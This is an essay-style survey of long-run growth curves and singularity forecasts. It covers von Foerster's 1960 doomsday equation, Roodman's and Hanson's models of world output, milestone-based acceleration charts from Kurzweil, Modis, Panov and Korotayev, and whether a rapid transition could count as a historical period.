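The most famous curve comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which predicted that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The paper fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

They began with a contrast between people and other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, and von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a sufficiently connected population stops competing with itself and plays as one side in a game against nature. A larger population would then live better and grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population, and the data gave a power of almost exactly 1, which makes growth hyperbolic:

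N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent over two thousand years. The date when the population would become infinite had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. The population biologist Joel Cohen said the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

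The paper also extends the curve backwards, which puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper itself therefore shows that a formula can fit two thousand years of data well and still give absurd results outside that period.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
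|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that world population was still above the paper's prediction in 1994, more than thirty years after publication and about halfway to the predicted date. It then fell behind very quickly. On the predicted date, the world had around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

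World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, whereas under the hyperbolic formula it would have kept rising. By 1980 growth was already slower than the formula predicted, but the total population stayed above the curve for well over another decade. Testing whether something is still growing hyperbolically therefore requires checking its growth rate as well as its size.

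Population left the curve because of the demographic transition. Better medicine, sanitation and food supplies lowered death rates first, while birth rates stayed high, so population grew unusually fast. Then people began having fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for that choice, which is a little unfair, because the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children, though it describes this as extraordinarily difficult. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to provoke people into acting and to show how badly extrapolation can fail when a system regulates itself.

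Families have now reached roughly that size, mostly without a peoplo-stat. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) describes an analysis by economists which finds that humanity is probably having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, the average is about 2.2 children per woman or lower. The economists expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations expected a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

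Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. The history of population growth is a reason for caution about relying on such a curve, since a formula that had worked for two thousand years failed within about 35 years. But whether AI could depart from the curve in the same way depends on what drove population growth, and von Foerster's discussion of coalitions was rather vague about that.

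### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise mechanism in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

Kremer argued that for most of history, better technology led to more people but hardly made anyone richer. When farmers grew more food, more of their children survived, until the population had grown enough to bring everyone back to subsistence. A larger population also had more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people. If p is the population and c is a constant, this gives dp/dt = cp², the equation behind von Foerster's curve.

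Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1500. As he predicted, the Old World had the best technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. With only five cases, however, the test cannot separate the effect of population from that of other advantages, such as having more animals and plants suitable for farming.

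Kremer's account also explains why population stopped following the curve. Once people are rich enough, they respond to further increases in income by having fewer children. New ideas therefore no longer lead to a larger population, although more researchers still produce more ideas.

AI could restore the missing link from greater wealth to more workers. People had smaller families as they grew richer, but if better software earns its owners more money, they can buy more chips and run more copies of it. This is the best reason to think that the failure of the doomsday forecast for 13 November 2026 is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens still depends on the returns to research effort and on how fast people can build chips and power stations.

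### One curve with random shocks

Since population no longer reflects how much people can produce, later writers have mostly used world output. In 2020 David Roodman studied world output since 10,000 BC for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety. His series starts at $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman used a toy economy to explain why growth might accelerate. It has four inputs: labour, equipment, skills and technology. Output equals the quantity of the first three multiplied by the level of technology. The economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. In every generation, each input grows by the amount of the previous output.

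| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology never improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. When the economy can invest in technology as well, output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, as Robert Solow did in the 1950s. The steady growth in Solow's model is partly a result of this assumption.

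Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward, to allow for events like the Black Death and the world wars. In the version that fits best, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. When the simulations started in 10,000 BC, the economy became infinite in 1527 in the median case, but one run reached that point before 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000. When they started in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

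Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the simulated economies still nearly always exploded in the end. He does not treat his model's date of 2047 as a forecast. New inventions take time to spread, and such delays prevent infinite output, as in Li and colleagues' model. In another version of Roodman's model, which included natural resources, the boom used them up and output collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

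He also tested whether a single curve fits the whole series. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low. If the model were right, the highs and lows should be scattered at random, but growth was too fast for the curve in the nineteenth century and has been too slow recently. This suggests that the industrial revolution was more than random variation around a smooth curve.

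### A few steady modes

Robin Hanson had already proposed a different description in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). His preferred model fits 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years, with a few growth modes, each a long stretch with a roughly constant growth rate.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Compared with the mode before |
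|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times faster |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times faster |

Hanson acknowledges that growth in brain size is not economic growth, but he included it because he thinks an economy like ours could not arise until an animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved.

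The table dates industry's dominance as late as 2020 because, in Hanson's model, that is when the industrial mode contributes as much as the rest of the economy. Each new mode begins earlier, as a tiny, fast-growing part of the old economy. Hanson suggests that the industrial mode may really be the growth of organised science, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when economic output was doubling only about once a century. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses a different method, a statistical model of the unlikely steps that led to the Industrial Revolution, and puts its start at about 1700, three centuries before Hanson's date.

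If the next mode were faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". A later revision of the paper described the evidence for a new mode within a century as weak and gave the doubling time in days.

The precision depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also tried simply adding four exponential curves together. That version has a farming mode with a doubling time of 860 years, an industrial mode with one of 15 years, and a mode between them with one of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. It uses the same number of adjustable parameters and fits the two million years of data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7. But its ratios give a next doubling time of between 0.05 and 4 years. The next economy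 could therefore double every nine days under one model or every four years under the other.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting the following century. World output grew 37-fold in that century. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the change to industry 40 years too late. The preferred model's doubling time of 6.4 years was nearly right, so Hanson trusts the growth rates more than the dates. His data count against the simplest hyperbola, since his best fit had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

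### What the early figures can support

Both readings depend on much the same data. Nobody measured world output in the Bronze Age, so economists estimate it by multiplying population by an income per person close to subsistence. Output estimates for years before about 1800 therefore mostly reflect the population estimates. For early population, many writers use an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their joking admission that they sometimes made numbers up.

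There is even less evidence for Hanson's hunting mode. For its first two million years, the only data are two estimates, based partly on genetics, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. A steady exponential passes close to both and to the estimates for 10,000 BC, but so would many other paths, including one with long declines during ice ages.

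In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that these figures cannot show that growth was speeding up before modern times. He took the population data from before 1700 and fitted a formula in which the growth rate depends on a power of the population. A power of 0 gives exponential growth, and a power of 1 gives von Foerster's curve. His confidence interval for the power ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data did not rule out a constant growth rate. He added that the data were also too unreliable to establish a constant rate.

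Garfinkel thought it at least as likely that growth jumped once or a few times as that it accelerated smoothly. Farming societies got their energy from plants and animals, moved goods no faster than a ship or a horse, and had almost no organised research. Those differences could explain why industrial economies grew faster, without any law of smooth acceleration. He also pointed out that potatoes and maize spread from the Americas after 1500 and probably raised population elsewhere. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time event.

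Paul Christiano replied that the data show roughly fivefold growth between the year 0 and 1700. At that rate, growth from 10,000 BC to the year 0 would have been about 13,000-fold. Nobody believes that, because the earliest estimates would have to be far too inaccurate. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point before industrialization.

This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. Christiano himself noted that if output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is much more plausible. An error of about a factor of two in that estimate could therefore remove most of the evidence. Even if he is right, the speed-up could have come in a burst when people took up intensive farming. Garfinkel cited archaeological research suggesting such bursts in several regions, though he was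 unsure how reliable it was.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether the power was 1, even though any power above 0 still leads to infinity in finite time. His own estimate for output was about 0.55. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and said the data were so bad that advanced statistics might add little to an ordinary argument.

Christiano also objected to Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industry. If growth depended on many things, such as transport, schooling, energy and law, they would normally improve at different times, and growth would rise gradually. A jump would require them all to change together. Garfinkel thought they had all changed within a few centuries, and that historians could partly explain why, though never very satisfyingly.

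The disagreement affects forecasts less than one might expect. Christiano said that even if he were wrong on every point, he would still conclude from history alone that growth might or might not accelerate again soon. Roodman noted that separate growth modes don't rule out a singularity. If each mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, a mode that doubles output every few hours could follow Hanson's next one within days.

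A more serious limitation is the small number of past transitions. Hanson's preferred model has only two in the economic record, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and he gets a third ratio by including brain size. Three ratios are too few to establish a general rule, even if they are similar.

### What each reading implies about duration

On Roodman's curve, each doubling of output takes about 32 per cent of the time left before output becomes infinite. If that happened at the start of 2047, output would double in four years starting in mid-2034, in one year starting in late 2043, and in one month starting in the autumn of 2046. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles over four years well before it doubles in one year.

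Because the growth curve is smooth, the length of the transition depends on where the count starts. The transition lasts 18 years if counted from when growth passes 10 per cent a year, and twice as long if the threshold is 5 per cent.

Hanson's modes make a change easier to date, and he sketched how the next one might happen. He assumed that the economy would double every 2.3 weeks in the new mode, and he chose 2041 as the year it first becomes noticeable. Growth that year is only 6 per cent above its usual rate, so 3 per cent growth would become about 3.2 per cent. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. The changeover takes about six years in this scenario, but it could start in any other year.

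The length of the transition depends on how the old and new economies interact. Hanson combined their outputs, x and y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is large, the new economy replaces the old one and the change is sharp, but when a is close to zero, each depends on the other and the change is gradual. His fit gave a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and a = 0.094 for industry, which needed farms to feed its workers and supplied those farms with machines.

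In this formula the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. One measure of the changeover is the time the new mode's weight takes to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. The table applies this measure to Hanson's figures.

| Change of mode | Value of a | Length of the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2.4 | About 5,000 years |
| Farming to industry | 0.094 | About 900 years |
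| Industry to the next mode, if as gradual as the last change | 0.094 | About 6 years |
| Industry to the next mode, if as sharp as the change to farming | 2.4 | About 3 months |

By this measure, the change to industry began in the late sixteenth century and will end in the 2460s. The next change would be far shorter because the new mode grows much faster, but we cannot tell from history whether it would take months or years. The change to AI might resemble the change to farming if machines replace workers outright, or the change to industry if machines still depend on people, mines and factories for a long time. If the next doubling time were four years, which is possible under the four-curve model, even a sharp change would take decades.

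Growth in 2025 and 2026 matches neither model well. Roodman's curve predicts world output growth of about 9 per cent a year, and Hanson's preferred model predicts about 6 per cent and rising, but the actual rate is still roughly 3 per cent. Both models already overestimated growth before anyone applied them to AI. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, so this one might too, but he says nobody can be sure.

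Ordinary growth now is evidence against a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, because such a curve should already be visible. It is much weaker evidence against a change of growth mode. In Hanson's sketch, growth is less than 0.4 per cent above its usual rate in the year before the change becomes noticeable, or 3.01 per cent instead of 3 at today's pace. Governments routinely revise their growth figures by more than that. A change as sharp as the one to farming would be nearly over before they had published figures for one quarter of it.

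## The singularity as the last entry in a list of milestones

Nobody can measure economic output before there were people, so writers who want to trace acceleration back to the origin of life count turning points instead, such as the first complex cells, stone tools and the printing press. On their lists, the turning points get closer together towards the present, and the singularity is the date at which the gaps would shrink to nothing. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, call the wider reasoning the Argument from Acceleration. It holds that progress has long been speeding up and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several decades. A list of milestones is evidence only for the claim about the past.

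### Six epochs and a countdown

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what holds and processes information in each.

| Epoch | What holds the information |
|---|---|
| First | Atoms and molecules |
| Second | DNA, in living things |
| Third | Brains |
| Fourth | Human technology, from papyrus to hard drives |
| Fifth | Human minds joined to computers |
| Sixth | Ordinary matter across the universe, reorganised to compute |

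In 2024, Kurzweil placed humanity in the fourth epoch. He expects the fifth to begin in 2029, when a machine passes a strict version of the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. In his account, each epoch supplies the means for the next, so the universe has always been heading toward the singularity.

*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* compares this scheme with those of Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, in which a long upward struggle ends in a state that gives meaning to everything before it. The resemblance is a reason to check whether the evidence leads to Kurzweil's last epochs or he arranged it to do so, though it doesn't make him wrong.

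That evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For each milestone, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how long until the next one. In the chart's data, for example, the printing press came 539 years before 2000 and the Industrial Revolution 225 years before, a gap of 314 years. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present.

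The data for one version came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen sets of milestones and concluded that change was already at its fastest. Kurzweil later used the same data to argue for a singularity.

### Panov's shrinking phases

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's. It has twenty turning points, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reproduces the list and gives Panov's estimate that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Using the middle of each date range, the factor for individual phases varies from about 0.9, where a phase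 was slightly longer than the one before, to about 7.

A series like this has infinitely many phases but a finite total length, as does Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings. The table starts with Panov's last four dates and then extends them using his average factor.

| Turning point | Year | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Printing and early manufacturing | 1500 | 335 |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 |
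| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc | 1991 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolated | 2006 | 5.8 |
| Extrapolated | 2012 | 2.2 |
| Extrapolated | 2014 | 0.8 |

The phases after 1991 add up to 41/(2.67 − 1), or about 24.6 years, so the series converges in mid-2015. By then the world should have gone through infinitely many changes as important as the Industrial Revolution.

The calculated date of the singularity depends heavily on where the calculation starts. Panov fitted the whole series and got 2004, which had already passed when he published the result in 2005. Calculating forward from his first phase, which lasted 2.5 billion years, gives a far earlier date. If every later phase were exactly 2.67 times shorter than the last, the series would have ended about three million years ago, before humans existed.

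### Korotayev's equation

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies long-run social change, converted the gaps between turning points into a rate, so a gap of 100 years gives a rate of 0.01 turning points per year. He fitted a curve of the form y = C/(t* − t)^β, where y is the rate, t is the year, t* is the date when the rate becomes infinite, and C and β are constants. He reports the fit as R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

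| List | C | β | Date of infinity (t*) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's, as used by Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Since β is almost exactly 1, both curves are simple hyperbolas. With C rounded to 2, the first curve gives one turning point per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829 and one per decade in 2009. Von Foerster's population curve has the same shape and nearly the same singularity date.

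Korotayev had doubted such lists, as he says most historians do, but the close match between the two equations changed his mind. He still has many complaints about how the milestones were chosen and dated. Modis used English-language sources and Panov mostly Russian ones, with none in common, and the two lists barely resemble each other for much of the history of life.

He also points out that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, although an exponential curve has no mathematical singularity. A few pages after the countdown chart, Kurzweil uses a drawing of a hyperbola to explain mathematical singularities, but he evidently didn't notice that the two curves have the same form.

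In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) says his singularity metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity. That explains his choice of word, but his estimate of the pace of technical change still conflicts with Korotayev's curve for the milestones in Kurzweil's own chart. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which would mean about a millionfold increase between 1800 and 2000. On Korotayev's curve, the rate grew about eightfold over the same period.

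Part of the confusion comes from the choice of time scale. If each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last, the rate of change is multiplied by 2.67 at every milestone, so it grows exponentially with the number of milestones. But because the milestones arrive faster and faster, the rate grows hyperbolically with calendar time.

In early December 2026, the curve for Modis's list implies about one turning point a year, and the curve for Panov's, taken literally, implies about one every two weeks. Korotayev, who did not expect such rates, thinks the singularity date marks an inflection, where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, and that the slowdown began a few decades before it. World population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s, and he cites several studies that found economic and technical growth had slowed since then.

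The fit alone doesn't show that a slowdown will follow, because the pattern could also break with a jump to a faster but finite rate. Korotayev's argument therefore depends on the comparison with population and on those other studies, all of which came out before AI systems did any significant research.

### Why the points fall on a line

A straight line on this kind of chart is easier to get than it looks. Suppose someone picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million and so on, down to 10 years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of the event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. The rate of change then follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the list is made, so a list made the same way in 1900 would put the singularity in 1900.

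A list shows a rising rate whenever the gaps between the chosen events grow in proportion to their distance from the present, whatever actually happened. But if an event happened every million years and the compiler included them all, the line would be flat.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how Modis sorted 302 events into time intervals that get wider further back in time, and made each cluster into one milestone. This method encourages gaps that grow with the milestones' ages. Every gap on his list is between a third and nine-tenths of the age of the milestone before it, and the ages run from 50 years to 10 billion. Over such a wide range, almost any list whose gaps are a moderate fraction of the ages will fit a hyperbola. Even if the gaps were random fractions between a tenth and nine-tenths, R² on logarithmic axes would still be about 0.99.

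In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) gives another reason not to rely on R², which Kurzweil displays on his charts. A nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, though either would be a terrible description of the other. He also accuses Kurzweil of mocking people who extrapolate straight lines on ordinary graph paper and then doing the same on logarithmic paper.

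The date of the singularity comes almost entirely from the last few milestones, because moving it by a century makes no visible difference to milestones a million years old. Fitting a curve to four billion years of history therefore makes the date look more authoritative than it is. According to Korotayev's equation for Modis's list, the time from each milestone to the singularity is about 2.054 times the gap to the next milestone. This gives a singularity in 2032 when calculated from the gap after the steam engine (1775), 2003 from the gap after the radio (1900), and 2042 from the gap after the transistor (1950).

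Change has still accelerated. People in 1900 lived through far more technical change in a lifetime than people did in 20,000 BC, and the population figures, which don't depend on a choice of milestones, show faster growth. But the straight line adds very little to that evidence.

### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil responded to the charge that he picked convenient events by combining lists from many authors. His chart used fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This is a fair answer if the worry is one person's taste, since individual preferences, such as a biologist's for flowering plants or a physicist's for stars, should average out.

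According to Modis, however, only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. Of the other three, one was his own set of guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who gave no dates, so Modis supplied them. The third was Modis's average of thirteen lists, which Kurzweil counted as a separate list. One of the twelve was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

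Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the authors share. They all lived in the late twentieth century, and most were interested in how the world led to people like them. Modis's list includes the first orangutan, and his calculations give it the same importance as the Industrial Revolution. Panov's list, which includes the oxygenation of the atmosphere and the extinction of the dinosaurs, ends with the fall of Communism. If a comparable empire had collapsed 40,000 years ago, it is hard to imagine anyone including it.

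Panov and Modis had no sources in common, but that doesn't solve this problem either, because two people who both remember recent events in more detail than old ones will produce similar curves from entirely different books.

Modis raises this objection himself. After someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. Fading memory alone, he writes, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones. If so, von Neumann in the 1950s, Kurzweil in 2005 and anyone else would see a singularity just ahead of them.

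Modis (2025) later tried to answer the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have lost track of any. This is reasonable, but it addresses only the danger of leaving out old events. He says people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI instantly, which could lead a list to include too many recent events.

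The dates in such lists can change a lot, even between versions of Modis's own data. The 2025 version moves the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000 years ago. It also adds 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Fitting a curve cannot correct errors like these, and logarithmic axes make them look small.

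Counting forward from the Big Bang even reverses the pattern. Physicists' lists tend to be crowded at the start, with the first particles forming in a fraction of a second, the first nuclei in minutes and the first atoms after several hundred thousand years. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* contrasts this slowing in the universe as a whole with the speeding up on Earth. Counting inventions can give yet another result. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, mentioned in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, put the peak of innovation in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. The columnist found him as unconvincing as Kurzweil.

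### Modis's peak

Modis agrees with Kurzweil that change has accelerated, but thinks it will slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so a shorter gap means more change. He thinks nothing grows exponentially for ever, and that growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off at a ceiling, with the most new change in the middle.

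He tried an exponential and an S-curve on his data, and the S-curve fitted slightly better. He called this a weak argument, but the two curves gave very different forecasts.

| Milestone after the Internet (1995) | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast failed. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), an update that began as a talk in 2021, reports that none of the forecast's five milestones had appeared. This is Modis's best evidence, because the forecast was about future events, which nobody could yet have selected as milestones.

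Modis counts AI as a milestone dating from 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve did. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, and the gap before that was 46 years, so the milestones were still getting closer together. Adding AI to his older list moves the singularity date given by Korotayev's ratio from 2029 to about 2052.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps his conclusion but moves the peak to AI. He expects a group of advances around 2050, in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing, to bring less change than AI did, and later milestones to arrive at longer and longer intervals. But he cannot yet calculate how much change AI brought, because that depends on the date of the next milestone. The predicted decline comes from the shape of the curve he chose, and no milestone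 has confirmed it yet.

He is right that growth has limits, but it is hard to tell in advance where they lie. In 2012 he expected Internet use outside America and the European Union to level off at a third of the population for some time. By 2024 about two-thirds of people worldwide were online.

If superintelligence arrived in the next few years, it would severely test Modis's curve, which has no milestone comparable to AI before about 2050. He might be able to avoid the problem by treating superintelligence as part of the AI milestone. His clusters are broad enough to combine electricity, the telephone and the aeroplane in one entry, so whether a period counts as one long revolution or several short ones can depend on who groups the events.

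### A ninth threshold

Big History is a field that treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one continuous story. Its founder, the historian David Christian, organises that story around eight thresholds, points at which something more complex appears. The last four are life, human beings, farming and the modern world.

The gaps between Christian's thresholds don't shrink by a constant factor. His 2018 book *Origin Story* dates the Sun to 4.5 billion years ago and life to 700 million years later. *Homo sapiens* appeared 3.8 billion years after that, farming 190,000 years after *Homo sapiens*, and the fossil-fuel revolution 9,800 years after farming. The gaps first grow about fivefold, then shrink 20,000-fold, then 19-fold. The later thresholds do come faster, but nobody could extrapolate a date from the list.

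His timeline includes a possible ninth threshold about a century from now, which he describes as a sustainable world order and marks with a question mark. He doesn't try to date it from a curve, and a curve could not date it anyway, because it depends on what people decide to do about the planet.

Akop Nazaretyan, another Big Historian, took the curves much more seriously. Korotayev quotes him as saying that the gaps between transitions vanish around the middle of the twenty-first century, and reports that Nazaretyan expected the next threshold to be more profound than farming or the modern revolution. Korotayev objects that Nazaretyan cited Panov for the mid-century date, although Panov's own date was 2004 and he soon turned to studying the slowdown of science and technology.

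David LePoire also expects a slowdown, but a long and eventful one. In a passage that Korotayev quotes, LePoire says that only half of all discoveries have been made when an S-curve reaches its inflection point. He counts three major phases so far (life, humanity and technological civilisation), and the symmetry of the curve suggests three more. The next one might include people enhanced by biotechnology and computers. The reasons he gave in 2013 for expecting a slowdown include more expensive energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. AI could weaken the second reason if it becomes as useful in physics as it has been in mathematics.

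Daily life might be easier after such an inflection. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* suggests that slower change would relieve people and organisations of much of the stress from outdated equipment, short-term investment and poorly tested technology.

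## Whether so short a change can be a historical period

Historians mostly divide the past into named stretches of time, such as the Middle Ages, rather than marking it with milestones. This practice is called periodisation, and anyone who proposes a period has to justify where it begins and ends. Periods in world history usually last for centuries, so a transition lasting weeks or months looks far too short to be one. This might be a problem for people who expect a short singularity, or it might only affect what they should call it.

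### What makes a period

*Periodization*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, defines a period as a group of points in time that share a unifying idea or a continuous process and differ from the points before and after them. The definition sets no minimum length.

Woolf's *Periodization* quotes the historian W. A. Green, who compared historians dividing up the past to biologists classifying animals, but added that biologists can touch what they classify. Historians need a theory of which changes matter most, and someone who thinks trade drives history will put the breaks between periods in different years from someone who thinks religion does. In *Periodizing world history*, Green (1995) argued that a single history of the whole world must also explain how the fates of its peoples were linked.

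According to ISKO, the philosopher James Griesemer studied how biologists divide an organism's development into stages, and concluded that each stage is a stretch of time that a single causal model can explain. A new stage begins where the explanation has to change. People who expect an intelligence explosion have such a model, in which machines designing better machines are the main cause of progress. By Griesemer's standard, the explosion would be a good period whether it took a week or a century. It would begin when machines became the main cause of progress in this way, and end when progress reached some limit.

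World historians are stricter about what counts as a period. Stearns, in *Rethinking the Long 19th Century in World History*, tests the period from about 1750 to the First World War by asking whether it suits many parts of the world, whether it contrasts clearly with the period before, and whether it has new themes. He rates it poorly. The dates suit Western Europe and India, for example, but not Russia or Japan, where the decisive reforms came in the later nineteenth century. He also calls the period "unusually short", although it lasted more than 160 years.

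If superintelligence changed as much as those predicting it expect, the singularity would easily pass the tests of contrast and new themes. It might still fail the geographical test, because a short change has less time than a long one to reach people, even if it is just as deep. A transition that began and ended within a year in a few Californian laboratories could be over before most of the world had felt any effect.

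The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff thought that historical periods are typically long. In *Periodization and Globalization*, the conclusion of his last book, he treats the Renaissance as only the final part of a long Middle Ages and says there have been few genuine revolutions, if any. He liked the historian François Furet's remark that the French Revolution lasted for almost the whole nineteenth century. But he set aside the question of how quickly one period gives way to another, because hardly anyone had been interested in it before modern times. His view that periods are long generalises from the European past, so it doesn't rule out a shorter one.

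Historians accept much shorter periods when their subject is smaller. ISKO notes that the Library of Congress files books on Japan under "Allied occupation, 1945–1952". Those seven years have obvious unity and fairly precise limits, but nobody would use them to divide world history.

### How long two earlier revolutions took

People most often compare the singularity with the Neolithic Revolution, when humans took up farming, and with the Industrial Revolution. Both were slow enough that how long they lasted depends heavily on what is counted.

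The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe popularised the name "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s. Wild wheat drops its seeds when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds on to them until someone threshes it. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated, partly from experiments with wild wheat, that early farmers could have turned wild wheat into domesticated wheat in 20 to 200 years just by the way they harvested and resowed it. In 2006 Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined ancient grain remains from Syria and Turkey and concluded that the change had taken more than a thousand years.

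Textbooks often date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. In the 1980s the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831, down from earlier estimates of about 3 per cent. His colleague Rondo Cameron went further and called the phrase "industrial revolution" a misnomer. Stearns attributes such objections to "fussy historians" and thinks they matter less in the long run, because half of Britain's people lived in towns by 1850. But he accepts that large parts of the population still lived in essentially pre-industrial conditions in 1900.

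| What is counted | Length |
|---|---|
| Domesticating wheat, at the speed Hillman and Davies thought possible | 20 to 200 years |
| Domesticating wheat, judging from ancient grain | More than 1,000 years |
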